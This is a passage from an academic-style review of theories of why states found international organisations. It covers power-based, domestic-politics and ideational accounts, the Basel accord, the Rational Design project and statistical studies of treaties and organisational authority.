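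Krasner argued in *Global Communications and National Power* (1991) that governments negotiating over global communications had mostly disagreed about which point on the frontier to choose, and that their relative power explained the outcome. His cases appear later, with the standards bodies, but the table can illustrate his general argument. If A is large enough to equip its own networks before B acts, B can choose only between payoffs of 2 and 0, and takes the 2. A could also threaten to close its market if B insists on the second standard. If the closure would lower B's payoff by 3, the second standard is worth only 1 to B, and B prefers the first. A strong state may also be able to decide who takes part in the talks.

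Without power or an institution to settle the matter, the states may do badly. If they choose at the same moment and neither knows what the other will do, then in the stable pattern each insists on its own standard two times in three. They fail to match five times in nine, and each averages about 1.33. That is less than the 2 either would get by accepting the other's standard, so B benefits even from a body that always favours A.

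Keohane and Martin concede that early functional work gave too little attention to conflicts over how states share gains. They argue that these conflicts can make institutions more important, because an organisation can single out one option that each state expects the others to accept. It can also keep track of gains over time. If A and B take turns over a series of similar choices, each averages 3, but each has to trust that its turn will come.

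Krasner's argument is compatible with the functional theory, which explains why both states want a common rule, and adds an account of whose rule they get. Evidence that every member of an organisation gained from it would not show whether shared interests or power mattered more. It would be more useful to know whose terms were adopted, and whether that state had proposed the best terms or merely had the biggest market.

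### Joining and still losing

In Krasner's example, B ends up better off than before, though with less than it wanted. Gruber (1999), in *Interstate Cooperation and the Hidden Face of Power*, argues that some states that join an organisation end up worse off than before it existed. He attributes this to what he calls go-it-alone power, the ability of some states to found an organisation without the others and so end the situation the others preferred. He developed the argument in *Ruling the World* (2000).

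Suppose two strong states and a weak one each have 3 today.

| | Each strong state | The weak state |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody founds an organisation | 3 | 3 |
| The strong states found one without the weak state | 5 | 1 |
| All three belong | 6 | 2 |

The weak state would prefer that everything stay as it is, but the strong states gain by going ahead with or without it, so it must choose between a payoff of 1 outside the organisation and 2 inside. It joins, and ends up 1 worse off than today. Nobody has threatened it, and an observer who saw only the signing ceremony would count it among the willing members. The three states' combined payoff has risen from 9 to 14, so the strong states could easily compensate the weak one, but they have no need to.

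Gruber's main case is the European Monetary System, which members of the European Community set up in 1979 to limit exchange-rate movements between their currencies. He argues that Italy and Britain would have preferred to keep floating rates, but that they joined because France and Germany could create a system without them, and being left out looked worse than joining.

This contradicts the functional theory's central claim that states create organisations for joint benefits. It is compatible with Keohane's requirement, which is only that a member be better off inside a regime than outside it. The weak state in the table meets that requirement because it gets 2 inside and 1 outside. But its membership does not then show that the organisation serves it, and much of the functional theory's appeal depends on being able to infer that from membership.

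Losers are hard to identify. Governments that sign reluctantly may be bargaining for better terms, or blaming foreign pressure for a policy they privately want. An investigator also has to show that the old situation would have lasted if the founders had done nothing. France and Germany did not take away the option of floating rates if currency markets had already made it too painful. Britain poses another problem for Gruber. It stayed out of the system's exchange-rate mechanism until 1990 and left two years later, so exclusion cannot have been unbearable for it throughout.

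Go-it-alone power also depends on whether a new body harms those who stay out. A trade bloc can divert business from its neighbours, and a group of large financial centres can make it harder for banks elsewhere to operate. Gruber's argument fits the IPCC poorly because the panel publishes its findings for everyone, so it does not harm outsiders in this way. The argument fits better where members can withhold a market or a technology.

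In a later chapter, *Power politics and the institutionalization of international relations*, Gruber adds that the states with most influence over an organisation's design are those that mind the existing situation least or can abolish it. Rosecrance, in *Has Realism Become Cost-Benefit Analysis?*, credits him with new insight into why states join bodies when power considerations suggest they should not, but disputes his explanation of why institutions have become stronger and more numerous. Even if some members lose out, that may not explain the general growth of institutions.

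### Founding a rival

States can also use go-it-alone power against an existing organisation. Julia Morse and Robert Keohane, in *Contested Multilateralism* (2014), describe competitive regime creation, in which dissatisfied states create a new body or informal arrangement to challenge the rules of an existing institution. They do this when they cannot change the existing institution and have a credible alternative to it. Germany, for instance, led the founding of the International Renewable Energy Agency in 2009, after years of complaints that the International Energy Agency favoured fossil fuels and nuclear power.

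This helps to explain why several bodies may do similar work. The overlap is puzzling if their only purpose is to save on transaction costs, because a second organisation means more meetings and another secretariat. Its founders may accept the extra cost to get rules they like better or to press the old body to reform. The argument may also apply to China's new AI organisation, discussed later.

Dissatisfied states sometimes stay in an organisation and challenge it from within. In *How Negative Institutional Power Moderates Contestation*, Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Kruck (2024) compared twelve cases and found that a dissatisfied power's strategy depends partly on its negative institutional power, roughly its ability to block what it dislikes from inside. They conclude that reforms which grant or deny states this ability can affect whether future challenges come from inside or outside. Founders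 who want to prevent rival organisations therefore have a reason other than fairness to share power.

### What weaker states get in return

The strong states that found an organisation often need weak states to join. In the table above, each strong state gets 6 if the weak state joins and 5 if it does not, which gives the weak state bargaining power. *Insuring the Weak* (Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans 2024) argues that a weak state can use this power to obtain legal safeguards. A right of veto lets it block a harmful decision, and a right of exit lets it threaten to leave.

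*How legal safeguards stabilise power relations in international organisations* summarises a study of the founding treaties of organisations created between 1945 and 2005. Exit clauses appear in 41 per cent of treaties that require unanimity, which gives every member a veto, in 57 per cent of those that require a majority with one vote per state, and in 77 per cent of those that give some votes more weight than others. One would expect this pattern if vetoes and exit clauses were substitutes. But many organisations with weighted votes are lenders that hold their members' capital, and their treaties may need rules on leaving for that reason too.

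The founding of the International Monetary Fund in 1944 is evidence of intent. Western powers claimed larger voting weights, and smaller states feared how they might use them. An adviser to the US State Department wrote that the right to withdraw limited the damage to small nations, because larger nations knew about this right and it "acts as a brake" on how they use their votes. Keohane's theory requires this kind of foresight, though here the founders foresaw a danger from power as well as a benefit from cooperation.

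Such safeguards do not help the states that lose out in Gruber's account. In the table, a weak state that leaves the organisation ends up with 1, because the strong states carry on without it, and it cannot get back the 3 it had at the start. An exit clause protects members against later abuse, but not against losses caused by the organisation's founding. Strong states can also use the clause, as the American withdrawals of January 2026 showed.

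Members may also want a dominant state to have influence. In *The Limits of Expertise in International Organizations*, Malis, Rosendorff and Smith (2026) model a development lender such as the World Bank. Its staff study a project and decide whether to recommend it, and the dominant state and the other members then decide whether to fund it. In the basic version, the dominant state cares only about a project's political value to itself, while the other members care mainly about development. The staff just want projects approved, but failed projects take up their effort and damage their reputation.

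Funding requires half of the weighted votes. If the hegemon has 16 per cent, about what the United States holds in the World Bank, a project needs about 40 per cent of the other members' votes when the hegemon supports it and 60 per cent when the hegemon opposes it. The staff therefore recommend projects the hegemon favours on weaker evidence of development value, without being told to. This fits studies, cited by Malis and colleagues, which find that countries aligned with Washington receive more money from the World Bank and receive it faster.

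Members accept the bias because they also benefit. The hegemon pays part of the costs, and the staff know more about the projects than the members do. If the members kept nearly all the votes, the staff would be warier of failure and would hold back projects that the members might have liked. The members therefore do best to give the hegemon a large share of the votes, but not so large that development no longer affects decisions. American influence has limits in practice. Malis and colleagues report that between January 1977 and April 1978 the United States opposed 10 loans at the international lenders and abstained on 17, and that all 27 went through.

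The model starts from Keohane's idea that organisations are valuable for their information, but it concludes, as he did not, that too much expertise can drive a member out. Very expert staff can persuade members to support a project on its merits alone, so they have less reason to please the hegemon, which may then leave. If the staff know too little, the other members may leave instead. The result depends on the staff being able to choose projects that suit the hegemon, so it applies more readily to a lender than to an inspectorate, whose staff have no loans to offer.

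## Theories that start from domestic politics, officials and ideas

The functional theory and the theories of power differ on who gains from an organisation, but both usually treat a state as a single actor that knows what it wants. The political scientist Robert Putnam suggested a way to avoid this assumption.

### Bargaining at two tables

Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, describes international negotiation as a two-level game. Heads of government negotiate a draft agreement with each other, and each then has to get it accepted by the people at home whose consent it needs, such as legislators, ministries and party colleagues. Putnam calls this second step ratification, and he includes informal consent, such as trade unions' willingness to tolerate an austerity programme. People at home can only accept or reject the draft, because any change would reopen the international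 talks.

A government's win-set is the set of drafts that would pass at home. Suppose two states want to share the cost of an inspectorate. State X's legislature will pay up to 60 per cent and state Y's up to 70 per cent, so any split in which X pays between 30 and 60 per cent will pass in both. If Y's legislature will pay no more than 50 per cent, X has to pay between 50 and 60 per cent, so Y gains from its legislature's lower limit. But if Y's legislature will pay no more than 30 per cent, X would have to pay at least 70 per cent, which its own legislature would reject. American negotiators used this kind of pressure in the Panama Canal talks by warning that the treaty would have to satisfy at least 67 senators.

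Functional theorists worry mostly about governments that cheat. Putnam also considers governments that intend to keep their word but cannot get an agreement approved at home, which he calls involuntary defection. President Wilson toured the United States to win support for the Treaty of Versailles, which contained the founding rules of the League of Nations, but the Senate still rejected it. The inspectorate in the earlier model detects hidden cheating, so it would not have helped. Domestic changes can make a government's promises easier to believe. Congress made such a change in 1974 when, after failing to ratify part of one trade deal, it promised to vote on future deals as a whole.

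Putnam's main case is the Bonn summit of 1978. West Germany promised a fiscal stimulus worth 1 per cent of national output, Japan promised new efforts to reach 7 per cent growth, and the United States promised to free its domestic oil prices by the end of 1980. The governments carried out almost all of this. In each country, a faction already wanted the policy that foreigners were demanding but could not overcome its opponents at home. Chancellor Schmidt privately favoured the stimulus but pretended to be reluctant until the end. The agreement contained no safeguards against cheating, even though Germany and Japan acted more than six months before President Carter decided on oil prices. The negotiators worried instead about whether Carter would be able to keep his promise.

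A divided country can therefore be easier to deal with than a united one. Suppose foreign governments could accept either of two drafts, A or B. If 90 per cent of voters would rather have no deal than B, only A can pass. If 45 per cent would accept only A, 45 per cent only B, and 10 per cent either, both drafts have 55 per cent support and either can pass. Keohane thought disorderly governments made good partners because outsiders could see how they worked. Putnam's reasoning suggests that outsiders may also find more allies inside them.

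The Bonn summit created no new organisation, so it is better evidence of how governments come to want an agreement than of why they create permanent organisations. Putnam's argument is compatible with the functional theory, because he explains where a government's preferences come from and which agreements it can deliver. But his argument makes the archives harder to interpret, because a ministry that praised an organisation's joint benefits in a memorandum may mainly have wanted foreign help against another ministry.

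### Binding the next government

A government can also use a foreign commitment against opponents who have not yet come to power. Moravcsik (2000), in *The Origins of Human Rights Regimes*, asks why European governments negotiated the European Convention on Human Rights in 1949 and 1950. The convention made it possible for individuals to bring complaints against their own governments before an international commission and court. The functional theory has difficulty explaining this, because human rights bodies mainly deal with what governments do inside their own borders and so are not designed to solve a problem between states.

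Moravcsik's answer is lock-in, a government's use of an international commitment to bind its successors. A government that fears its successors will undo democracy can give some authority to a court they do not control. The court has no police, but a ruling that a government has broken the convention can alert opponents at home, and perhaps governments abroad, that democracy is in danger. The drawback, which he calls the sovereignty cost, is that the court may also reject laws the present government likes.

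Suppose a government has a 0.4 chance of losing office to a party that would reverse its policy, and it counts a reversal as a loss of 5. Its expected loss is 0.4 × 5 = 2. If an international commitment would prevent the reversal, and the government counts being bound as a loss of 1, it is better off committing. If the chance of losing office is only 0.1, the expected loss is 0.5 and the government is better off not committing. The break-even chance is 0.2, or 0.4 if the commitment would stop only half of all reversals.

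Losing office is not enough to create this demand. British governments regularly lose elections, but their successors keep holding elections. If the outgoing party would lose 1 instead of 5 from a change of government, its expected loss at a 0.4 chance is only 0.4, which is less than the burden of being bound. A dictatorship may have much to fear from its successors, but a rights court would object to so much of what it does that the burden of binding itself would be far greater than 1. Moravcsik therefore expects the strongest support from new democracies.

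He tested this on two questions that divided the negotiators, whether all members would have to accept the court's authority and whether all would have to let individuals bring cases. All six new democracies (Austria, France, Iceland, Ireland, Italy and West Germany) wanted both to be compulsory. Of the seven established democracies, only Belgium did, and it had first taken the other side. Britain opposed compulsory enforcement, as did Greece and Turkey, which he classes as unstable or undemocratic. The United States took no part in the talks. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that great powers or long-established democracies pressed the system on everyone else.

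The debates also provide evidence of motive. Pierre-Henri Teitgen, the convention's chief French advocate, asked whether fascism would have triumphed in Italy if an international court had tried the murder of the socialist politician Matteotti. Moravcsik found no document in which governments considered using threats or inducements to make others join.

The evidence covers only 15 countries, and the age of a democracy is a rough measure of the danger it faces. Ireland and Iceland count as new democracies, but neither was obviously close to dictatorship in 1950. Lock-in also does not fully explain why the new democracies wanted compulsory rules for everyone, since a government can bind itself under an optional clause. The convention made both clauses optional. Teitgen also wanted to keep Germany democratic to protect French security, which is closer to a functional motive. *Why Governments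 Cede Sovereignty* also objects that Moravcsik and later researchers studied decisions that do not necessarily give an organisation real authority to monitor and publicise antidemocratic behaviour.

Like the functional theory, the lock-in argument assumes that founders look ahead and that credible promises are valuable. But it holds that a particular government gains at the expense of its rivals at home. With a risky technology, for example, a government that has closed a weapons programme might invite inspectors to make it harder for its successors to reopen it, even if no other state had asked for inspections.

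### Bank capital and the Basel accord

Governments may also try to settle a domestic dispute by making foreigners bear the cost. Scholars disagree about whether this happened in the 1988 Basel accord on bank capital, the owners' money that absorbs a bank's losses. The Basel Committee, an informal organisation of bank supervisors, wrote the accord. It required internationally active banks to hold capital worth at least 8 per cent of their assets, with loans weighted by risk.

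Capital makes a bank safer but more expensive to run. Kapstein (1989), in *Resolving the regulator's dilemma*, imagines two banks with $100 of assets each, one with $5 of capital and the other with $2.50. If both banks' owners demand a 50 per cent return, the first has to earn $2.50 and the second only $1.25, so the second can charge its customers less. A government that requires more capital may therefore lose business to countries with weaker rules, so each government is tempted to relax its own. On this largely functional reading, a common minimum capital requirement helped governments solve a shared problem. Kapstein also credits growing shared knowledge about the risks and leadership by the United States and Britain.

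Oatley and Nabors (1998), in *Redistributive Cooperation*, deny that the accord offered joint gains. They argue that American policymakers wanted to solve a political problem at home by shifting income from Japanese banks to American ones. Oatley, in *The Dilemmas of International Financial Regulation*, describes how the problem arose. The nine largest American banks had lent 140 per cent of their capital to Mexico, Argentina and Brazil, which then could not service their debts. The American government wanted the International Monetary Fund to help the debtors, which required $8.4 billion from Congress. Congress agreed but demanded that the banks hold more capital. The banks objected that they already faced tough competition from Japanese banks under different rules, so Congress linked the higher requirements to an international agreement.

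Official documents confirm part of this account. According to GAO, Congress's auditor, a 1983 act directed the Federal Reserve and the Treasury to encourage other countries to maintain or improve their banks' capital. American supervisors and the Bank of England later agreed on a standard. Their *Agreed Proposal of the United States Federal Banking Supervisory Authorities* gives its main aim as bringing together the policies of countries with major banking centres, which fits either reading. Banks that did business in New York and London had reason to take the standard seriously, whatever their own governments thought. Oatley and Nabors say that the other governments accepted the accord only after the United States had used its financial power to end the status quo. If so, the United States used what Gruber calls go-it-alone power for domestic political reasons.

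The two readings differ mainly on whether competition between strict and lax regulators was a shared problem. Oatley argues that national rules could keep banks safe and that governments only needed to agree on who would supervise which bank. But he accepts that a country with strict rules may lose business to others. If all governments preferred strict rules everywhere to lax rules everywhere, they faced a Prisoner's Dilemma, and a common minimum could help them all. If Japan preferred to keep its advantage, the accord was a transfer at Japan's expense. Deciding between the two readings requires knowing what the Japanese government wanted before the Americans put pressure on it.

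*Impact of the 1988 Basle Accord on International Banks* (1996) looked for a transfer in share prices. Shareholders in Japanese banks gained 31.63 per cent, while the effects on shareholders in other banks were not significant. This is evidence that the accord did not remove Japan's advantage, though the Americans may still have tried to remove it and misjudged the accord's effects. Higher share prices also do not show that banks became safer, which was the accord's benefit according to the functional reading. Oatley suspects that the accord may have made them less safe, because a bank needed as much capital for a loan to a top-rated company as for one to a heavily indebted start-up, and could charge the start-up more.

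Simmons (2001), in *The International Politics of Harmonization*, argues that most common financial rules of the 1980s and 1990s came less from mutual adjustment than from decisions that the dominant financial centres imposed. US financial markets are so large that the United States can set rules to suit itself and wait for others to respond. When other regulators have reasons to diverge from its rules and their divergence would harm the dominant centre, she expects it to put pressure on them through international institutions. She also points out that international organisations for finance are much less developed than those for trade. If states founded organisations mainly to reduce uncertainty and transaction costs, finance should have been a good candidate for strong ones, because its markets are large and volatile.

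### Regulators who prefer informality

Roger uses the Basel Committee, which is not based on a treaty, to illustrate his explanation of why governments create informal organisations. He counts 31 such organisations in 1975 and 179 in 2005. Like Keohane, he starts with a cross-border problem, but he then asks which part of each government takes charge of it.

Ministries under elected politicians tend to prefer a treaty. Signing one can impress voters, and it is hard to leave, so it offers the lock-in that Moravcsik describes. Independent agencies, such as central banks and securities regulators, tend to prefer an informal body because a treaty would give legislators, lawyers and diplomats more opportunity to interfere in their work.

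Ministries and agencies do not always get their first choice. A ministry that cannot get a treaty accepted at home may settle for a less formal arrangement. In the late 1940s, opposition in the United States blocked the planned International Trade Organization, and American policymakers built up the GATT instead. Roger counts the GATT as an informal organisation, though it began as a trade agreement. An agency may have to share control with ministries. When competition policy began to overlap with trade in the 1980s, American and European trade officials became more involved in it. They were more willing than the competition agencies to take the subject to the World Trade Organization, a formal body.

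If governments disagree about the form of a new body, Roger expects the most powerful one to get its way. European states may have wanted something more formal than the GATT, but they had to follow the United States. Governments agreed on the form of the Basel Committee because central banks and regulators dominated banking policy in the countries concerned, and all preferred an informal body.

Roger considers the functional theory incomplete rather than wrong. He objects, for example, that organisations doing the same work in different regions, such as combating money laundering, often have different legal forms. But his own explanation can be hard to distinguish from the functional one, because independent regulators often deal with technical subjects that change quickly, where a functionalist would also expect informal bodies.

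### International officials, experts and ideology

The staff of existing organisations also help found new ones. Tana Johnson argues in *Organizational Progeny* (2014) that they use this role to protect the new bodies from control by governments. They know the subject and can offer a draft while governments are busy with other things. They may seek funding that no single state can cut off, or rules that make it harder for a member to block decisions. They may do this because they believe in the work or because a new body brings jobs and influence.

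Johnson's argument allows that governments may find the organisation useful, since they can still reject the draft. But it makes an organisation's form weaker evidence of what governments wanted. A functionalist may take a secretariat's independence as a sign that states needed a neutral judge, when officials who helped write the rules had proposed that independence.

Experts can influence governments before those governments know what they want. Peter Haas (1992) uses the term "epistemic community" for a network of recognised experts who share beliefs about what causes a problem and what governments should do about it. He expects these communities to have the most influence when a problem is new and complicated. Haas had earlier studied efforts to clean up the Mediterranean. He found that Algeria's government at first saw pollution controls as a threat to the country's development, but became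 more cooperative as its own environmental specialists gained influence.

Haas explains why a government comes to believe that it has a problem and that cooperation would help, a belief that Keohane's theory takes as given. In Kapstein's account of Basel, shared knowledge explains that belief. But governments can choose their experts, and a group of scientists may become influential because its advice suits what ministers already wanted. An investigator therefore needs to show that the advice came first and changed the ministers' minds.

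Martha Finnemore (1993) found that an international organisation could teach governments new goals. From the mid-1950s, many states set up science policy bodies, including states with very few scientists. She concluded that they did so because UNESCO, the United Nations body for education, science and culture, had taught them that directing science was part of a modern state's job. The states' own needs did not explain the pattern. In *Rules for the World* (2004), she and Michael Barnett argued more generally that international organisations use their reputation for expertise and impartiality to define problems and acceptable solutions.

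If an organisation creates the demand for its own work, that demand cannot explain why states founded it. With this point, Finnemore and Barnett challenge the functional theory itself, rather than only explaining where preferences come from. But their argument explains how organisations grow and spread better than how the first ones began, since UNESCO could teach governments only after they had founded it. The argument could still explain the founding of a later organisation that grew out of an earlier one.

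Erik Voeten, in *Ideology and Theories of International Institutions*, says that scholars who study ideas have focused on norms, culture and identity and neglected ideology. He describes international cooperation and competition as happening in an ideological space with only a few dimensions. If three states stand at 1, 3 and 9 on one such dimension and existing policy is at 5, an organisation that moves policy to 3 brings it closer to the first two states. But policy is then 6 away from the third state instead of 4, so that state may oppose the organisation even if it would find some of its services useful. Voeten sees his approach as partly a complement to the functional theory. States that share a practical problem can still disagree about the kind of world order in which they want to solve it.

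### What each account predicts

A badly designed organisation may still be consistent with some of these accounts. In *Making Sense of the Design of International Institutions* (2019), Voeten notes that different theories trace bad design to domestic politics, power, culture or path dependence, in which early choices limit later ones. A more useful test is what evidence an investigator should find if each account were right. Moravcsik set out such predictions in a table for human rights, and the table below does so for international organisations in general.

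Some of the predictions overlap. A powerful state may propose an organisation to impose its terms, or because it is the only one that gains enough to make organising the others worthwhile. The timing and who lost are usually more informative than who made the proposal. A single case can also involve several motives, as Basel may have.

| | Functional | Power | Domestic politics | Ideas and officials |
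|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who proposes it?** | A government that expects to gain more than it spends on organising the others | A dominant state, or a few states that can go ahead alone | A government or agency that faces opponents at home | Experts, or staff of existing organisations |
| **When?** | When states have more business with one another, or need better information to trust a promise | When a strong state can impose its terms, or dissatisfied states can found a rival | When a government fears its successors or needs a way out of a quarrel at home | When experts agree on a problem, or a new idea spreads among governments |
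| **Who gets in?** | States whose membership makes the work more useful | States that the founders need or can put under pressure | States whose membership makes the commitment stronger or protects firms at home | States that share the founders' beliefs, or that officials hope to persuade |
| **What powers does it get?** | Those the problem requires, such as inspection where cheating is tempting | Those that strong states can control or avoid | Binding powers for lock-in, but informal ones where regulators lead | Wide freedom for experts and staff |
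| **Who loses?** | Perhaps outsiders, but no member is worse off than it would be outside | Weaker states, including some members | Opponents at home, and sometimes foreign firms | Governments with other beliefs, or those that lose control of the staff |
| **What happens when power or governments change?** | It survives if members still find it useful | Strong states change its rules, leave it or found a rival | It restrains the next government if lock-in works, but may lose support if it served only a passing quarrel | It survives if its ideas keep their hold or its staff find new work for it |

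## Statistical studies of treaties and organisations

If states design organisations to solve problems, organisations that deal with similar problems should resemble one another. In their 2001 Rational Design project, Koremenos and colleagues turned this idea into testable predictions about which problems should lead states to choose more or less of each of the five features described earlier (membership, scope, centralisation, control and flexibility). Eight articles by other scholars then applied the predictions to subjects ranging from airline regulation to prisoners of war.

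Koremenos and colleagues named four kinds of cause: the temptation to cheat, conflict over shares, the number of states involved and how unequal they are, and uncertainty. They divided uncertainty into three forms because each calls for a different remedy. A state may not know what others are doing, what they want, or what effects an agreement will have. Inspections, for example, can reduce uncertainty about what a government is doing, but not about how the climate will respond to its emissions.

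### Sixteen conjectures and eight case studies

The project produced 16 predictions, which its organisers called conjectures because they had not derived them formally from a single model. One is that states will centralise more when they are unsure of each other's behaviour. The same reasoning supports the inspectorate in the earlier model, but Koremenos and colleagues add that a central body can also interpret the behaviour it observes. For example, the World Trade Organization has to authorise retaliation against a state that breaks its rules, so other members are unlikely to mistake the retaliation for a new violation.

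Another conjecture is that states will restrict membership when the temptation to cheat is strong. Free riding gets easier as a group grows, so states may do better in a small club that limits its benefits to members who contribute. A third conjecture is that states that cannot foresee an agreement's effects will want flexibility, such as escape clauses or expiry dates, because otherwise a shock might force them to break or abandon the agreement. Koremenos and colleagues also expected states that contribute more to demand more control, as the large economies did in the International Monetary Fund.

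*Rational Design* (Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal, 2001), the project's closing article, brought the results together. The table lists six of the conjectures and includes weak or qualified results in its counts.

| Conjecture | Tests in favour | Tests against |
|---|---|---|
| A stronger temptation to cheat leads to narrower membership | 0 | 3 |
| A stronger temptation to cheat leads to more centralisation | 3 | 1 |
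| More uncertainty about behaviour leads to more centralisation | 2 | 1 |
| More states lead to more centralisation | 2 | 0 |
| More unequal contributors lead to more unequal control | 1 | 0 |
| More uncertainty about effects leads to more flexibility | 5 | 0 |
| **All 16 conjectures** | **28** | **9** |

The membership conjecture failed partly because it assumed that exclusion hurts the excluded state. If a country's factories dump chemicals in a river, the countries downstream gain nothing by keeping that country out of their agreement. In the environmental case study, Ronald Mitchell and Patricia Keilbach found that the Netherlands had to compensate France for reducing pollution of the Rhine.

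The results on cheating and centralisation are weaker than they look. In the two cases that fully supported the conjecture, the central actor was not an international organisation. One case concerned private firms that take their disputes to arbitration, and in the other the United States was the central actor. The evidence against the conjecture came from James Morrow's study of prisoners of war, where soldiers on the battlefield are tempted to break the rules and their own commanders have to restrain them.

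Conjectures based on uncertainty received much more support, with 13 results in favour. Koremenos and colleagues concluded that much of what scholars call an enforcement problem is a lack of information, since a state that cannot see what another is doing will fear cheating. This agrees with Keohane's emphasis on information.

### How much the cases prove

In *The Limits of "Rational Design"* (2003), John Duffield, a political scientist at Georgia State University, argued that the organisers had claimed too much. He pointed out that nine of the 16 conjectures came up in two case studies or fewer. Of the other seven, only the one linking flexibility to uncertainty about effects had consistent support.

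He also doubted that all eight articles were tests. Two were mainly mathematical. Andrew Kydd's article on NATO, for example, assumed different levels of uncertainty in a model rather than measuring them. Three more dealt with something other than states designing an institution, such as firms choosing among existing forms of arbitration. That left two or three articles that could test the conjectures systematically.

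Measurement was another difficulty. The conjectures are about degree, such as how strong a temptation is, but most of the case studies recorded only whether a problem was present. World politics always involves some uncertainty, so a researcher who looks for it will find it whatever design the states chose. Researchers also measured the same feature in different ways. For membership, Kydd looked at how strict NATO's entry criteria were, while Robert Pahre counted the states that joined a trade regime.

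Duffield's most serious objection was that Koremenos and colleagues had left power out of their list of causes. They had argued that this would distort their results only if power was correlated with the causes they included, and they saw no reason to think it was. Duffield replied that power affects how much a state fears a rival's relative gains and how much it suffers when others cheat. A weak state next to a strong one may face a severe enforcement problem because it is weak. If so, researchers who leave out power may attribute its effects to the enforcement problem.

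In *Moving Forward, One Step at a Time* (2003), Koremenos and colleagues, who organised the project, answered that they had deliberately limited it to explicit, observable arrangements. They accepted that its evidence came from case studies, but thought that the project's other strengths made this evidence count for more. This is a fair defence of the project as a beginning, but it does not answer the objection about power. In *Driving with the Rearview Mirror* (2001), Alexander Wendt had made the related complaint that the project did not consider rival explanations. The organisers had chosen not to because they thought evidence could test a theory without reference to its rivals. Such a test can show that a theory is wrong, but when several theories predict the same design, finding that design does not help to choose between them.

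### A random sample of treaties

For *The Continent of International Law* (2016), Koremenos drew a random sample of 234 agreements on economics, the environment, human rights and security that governments had registered with the United Nations. Random sampling ensured that the agreements were not picked to suit the theory. The sample includes many obscure treaties that scholars of the large organisations had ignored.

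About half of the agreements provide for settling disputes, and just over half have some form of monitoring. Over 80 per cent of the economic agreements have an end date, compared with just over half of the environmental ones. End dates are surprising if states sign treaties to bind themselves, because a promise that expires binds them less. Koremenos argues that states limit an agreement's duration when they are unsure how its benefits will turn out, so that they can renegotiate it. Statistical tests on the sample support her argument.

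Her figures on monitoring are the most relevant to dangerous technologies. Intergovernmental organisations have a formal role in monitoring 63 per cent of disarmament agreements, but less than a quarter of other security agreements. A functional theorist would expect this difference, because a state that disarms while its rival secretly keeps its weapons is in great danger. States that only agree to hold joint exercises have less to fear from cheating.

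The typical agreement does not create an intergovernmental body. When states provide for punishment, they usually assign it to an organisation that already exists. States can therefore need monitoring or punishment without needing a new organisation. Most of the evidence in the sample concerns how states write treaties.

To test her theory, Koremenos also had to establish which problems each agreement was meant to solve. The project's University of Michigan website, *The Continent of International Law*, lists 12 such problems, which may occur alone or together. Koremenos (2009) explained in an earlier working paper that researchers identified them from background research and knowledge of the subject. This is more systematic than relying on the separate judgements of case-study writers, but it still involves judgement. A researcher who knows that a treaty has inspectors may be more likely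 to conclude that its members were tempted to cheat. A stricter test would use coders who had not seen the treaty's design.

A treaty's text can also be misleading. Koremenos (2011) asked why states wrote detailed punishments into the International Coffee Agreements but none into the Non-Proliferation Treaty, even though building a nuclear bomb is more dangerous than cheating on coffee exports. She argues that states sometimes leave punishments out of a treaty on purpose and rely on informal ones. If she is right, a dataset that records only written provisions will make some of the most serious agreements look weak. Datasets of registered treaties also leave out informal arrangements such as the Basel accord and FATF's mandate.

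### Function and community

In *A Theory of International Organization* (2019), Liesbet Hooghe, Tobias Lenz and Gary Marks studied organisations instead of agreements, and followed them over time. They argue that the functional theory is necessary but incomplete. Governments give organisations authority because it makes joint work easier, but how much they are willing to give depends on whether their peoples see themselves as a community, with shared norms and some sense of common identity. States with little in common can still set up an organisation for a specific task, though they will be more reluctant to sign an open-ended agreement to cooperate.

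*Measuring International Authority* (Hooghe, Marks and colleagues, 2017) scores 76 major organisations on two kinds of authority for each year they existed between 1950 and 2010. Delegation is the authority that states give to bodies they do not directly control, such as a secretariat or court. Pooling is the authority they give to one another by accepting binding decisions without a national veto. An organisation may have a strong secretariat and still let every member block its decisions.

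In their *Online appendix*, Hooghe, Lenz and Marks (2019) estimate that organisations whose members are more alike in culture, geography and political institutions are much more likely to have open-ended founding agreements, and that organisations with such agreements then take on more policies. The European Union went from 4 of 25 listed policies to 24 as it grew from six members to 28.

More policies in turn bring more authority. Each additional policy goes with a rise of about 0.015 in delegation and 0.010 in pooling, on scales from 0 to 1. This effect is functional, since an organisation with more business needs staff to prepare it and voting rules that prevent deadlock. Public controversy about an organisation reduces both kinds of authority.

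The measures of community and of open-ended agreements need some caution, because Hooghe and colleagues multiply each by the organisation's age, expecting the effects to build up. Both measures therefore tend to rise every year, as the number of policies often does, so they can seem related to policies even if neither causes the other. Hooghe and colleagues include a count of years in their estimates to guard against this, and the link between open-ended agreements and policies remains.

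One of their tests went against the functional theory. If states create authority to manage their dealings with one another, organisations whose members trade more with each other should have more authority. Among 34 organisations that deal with trade, those whose members traded more did have more authority, but the relationship disappeared once they allowed for other differences. They note that this fits poorly with theories such as Keohane's. A functionalist could answer that the amount of trade is a poor measure of need, because countries that already trade freely may have few disputes left to settle.

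An organisation with a single task central to state power, such as defence or currency, scores 0.13 lower on pooling than one with a task such as transport. States that fear deception have more reason to want an organisation with authority, but they also have more to lose by giving up their veto. The inspectorate model included only the first of these considerations.

Comparisons between organisations can also give a different answer from comparisons over time. Hooghe and Marks (2014) compared 72 organisations as they stood in 2010 and found that those with a broader range of policies delegated more but pooled less. The later study followed each organisation over time and found that both delegation and pooling rose as it took on more policies. The two findings are compatible, because organisations with many policies may start with less pooling and still increase it as their work grows. But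 someone who saw only the 2010 comparison might wrongly conclude that widening an organisation's range of work makes states keep their vetoes.

Hooghe and colleagues acknowledge that their data do not record what kind of cooperation problem each organisation faces, so they test the functional theory using each organisation's workload rather than its members' temptation to cheat. They also do not examine struggles over who gains most. They note that the whole period they study falls within the American-led order after 1945, so their results may not hold under a different order.

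### Joining, drafting and closing

Edward Mansfield and Jon Pevehouse tested an explanation from domestic politics in *Democratization and International Organizations* (2006). They reasoned, much as Moravcsik had, that leaders of new democracies can make their reforms more believable by joining an international organisation. Using membership data from 1965 to 2000, they found that states moving towards democracy were more likely than others to join such organisations.

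This extends the lock-in argument well beyond the 15 countries in Moravcsik's study, but the pattern has other possible causes. A new democracy may join to gain aid or recognition, or because an organisation that excluded it under dictatorship now admits it. Even a government that joins to bind its successors can often use an organisation that others created for another purpose, so its motive does not show why the organisation exists.

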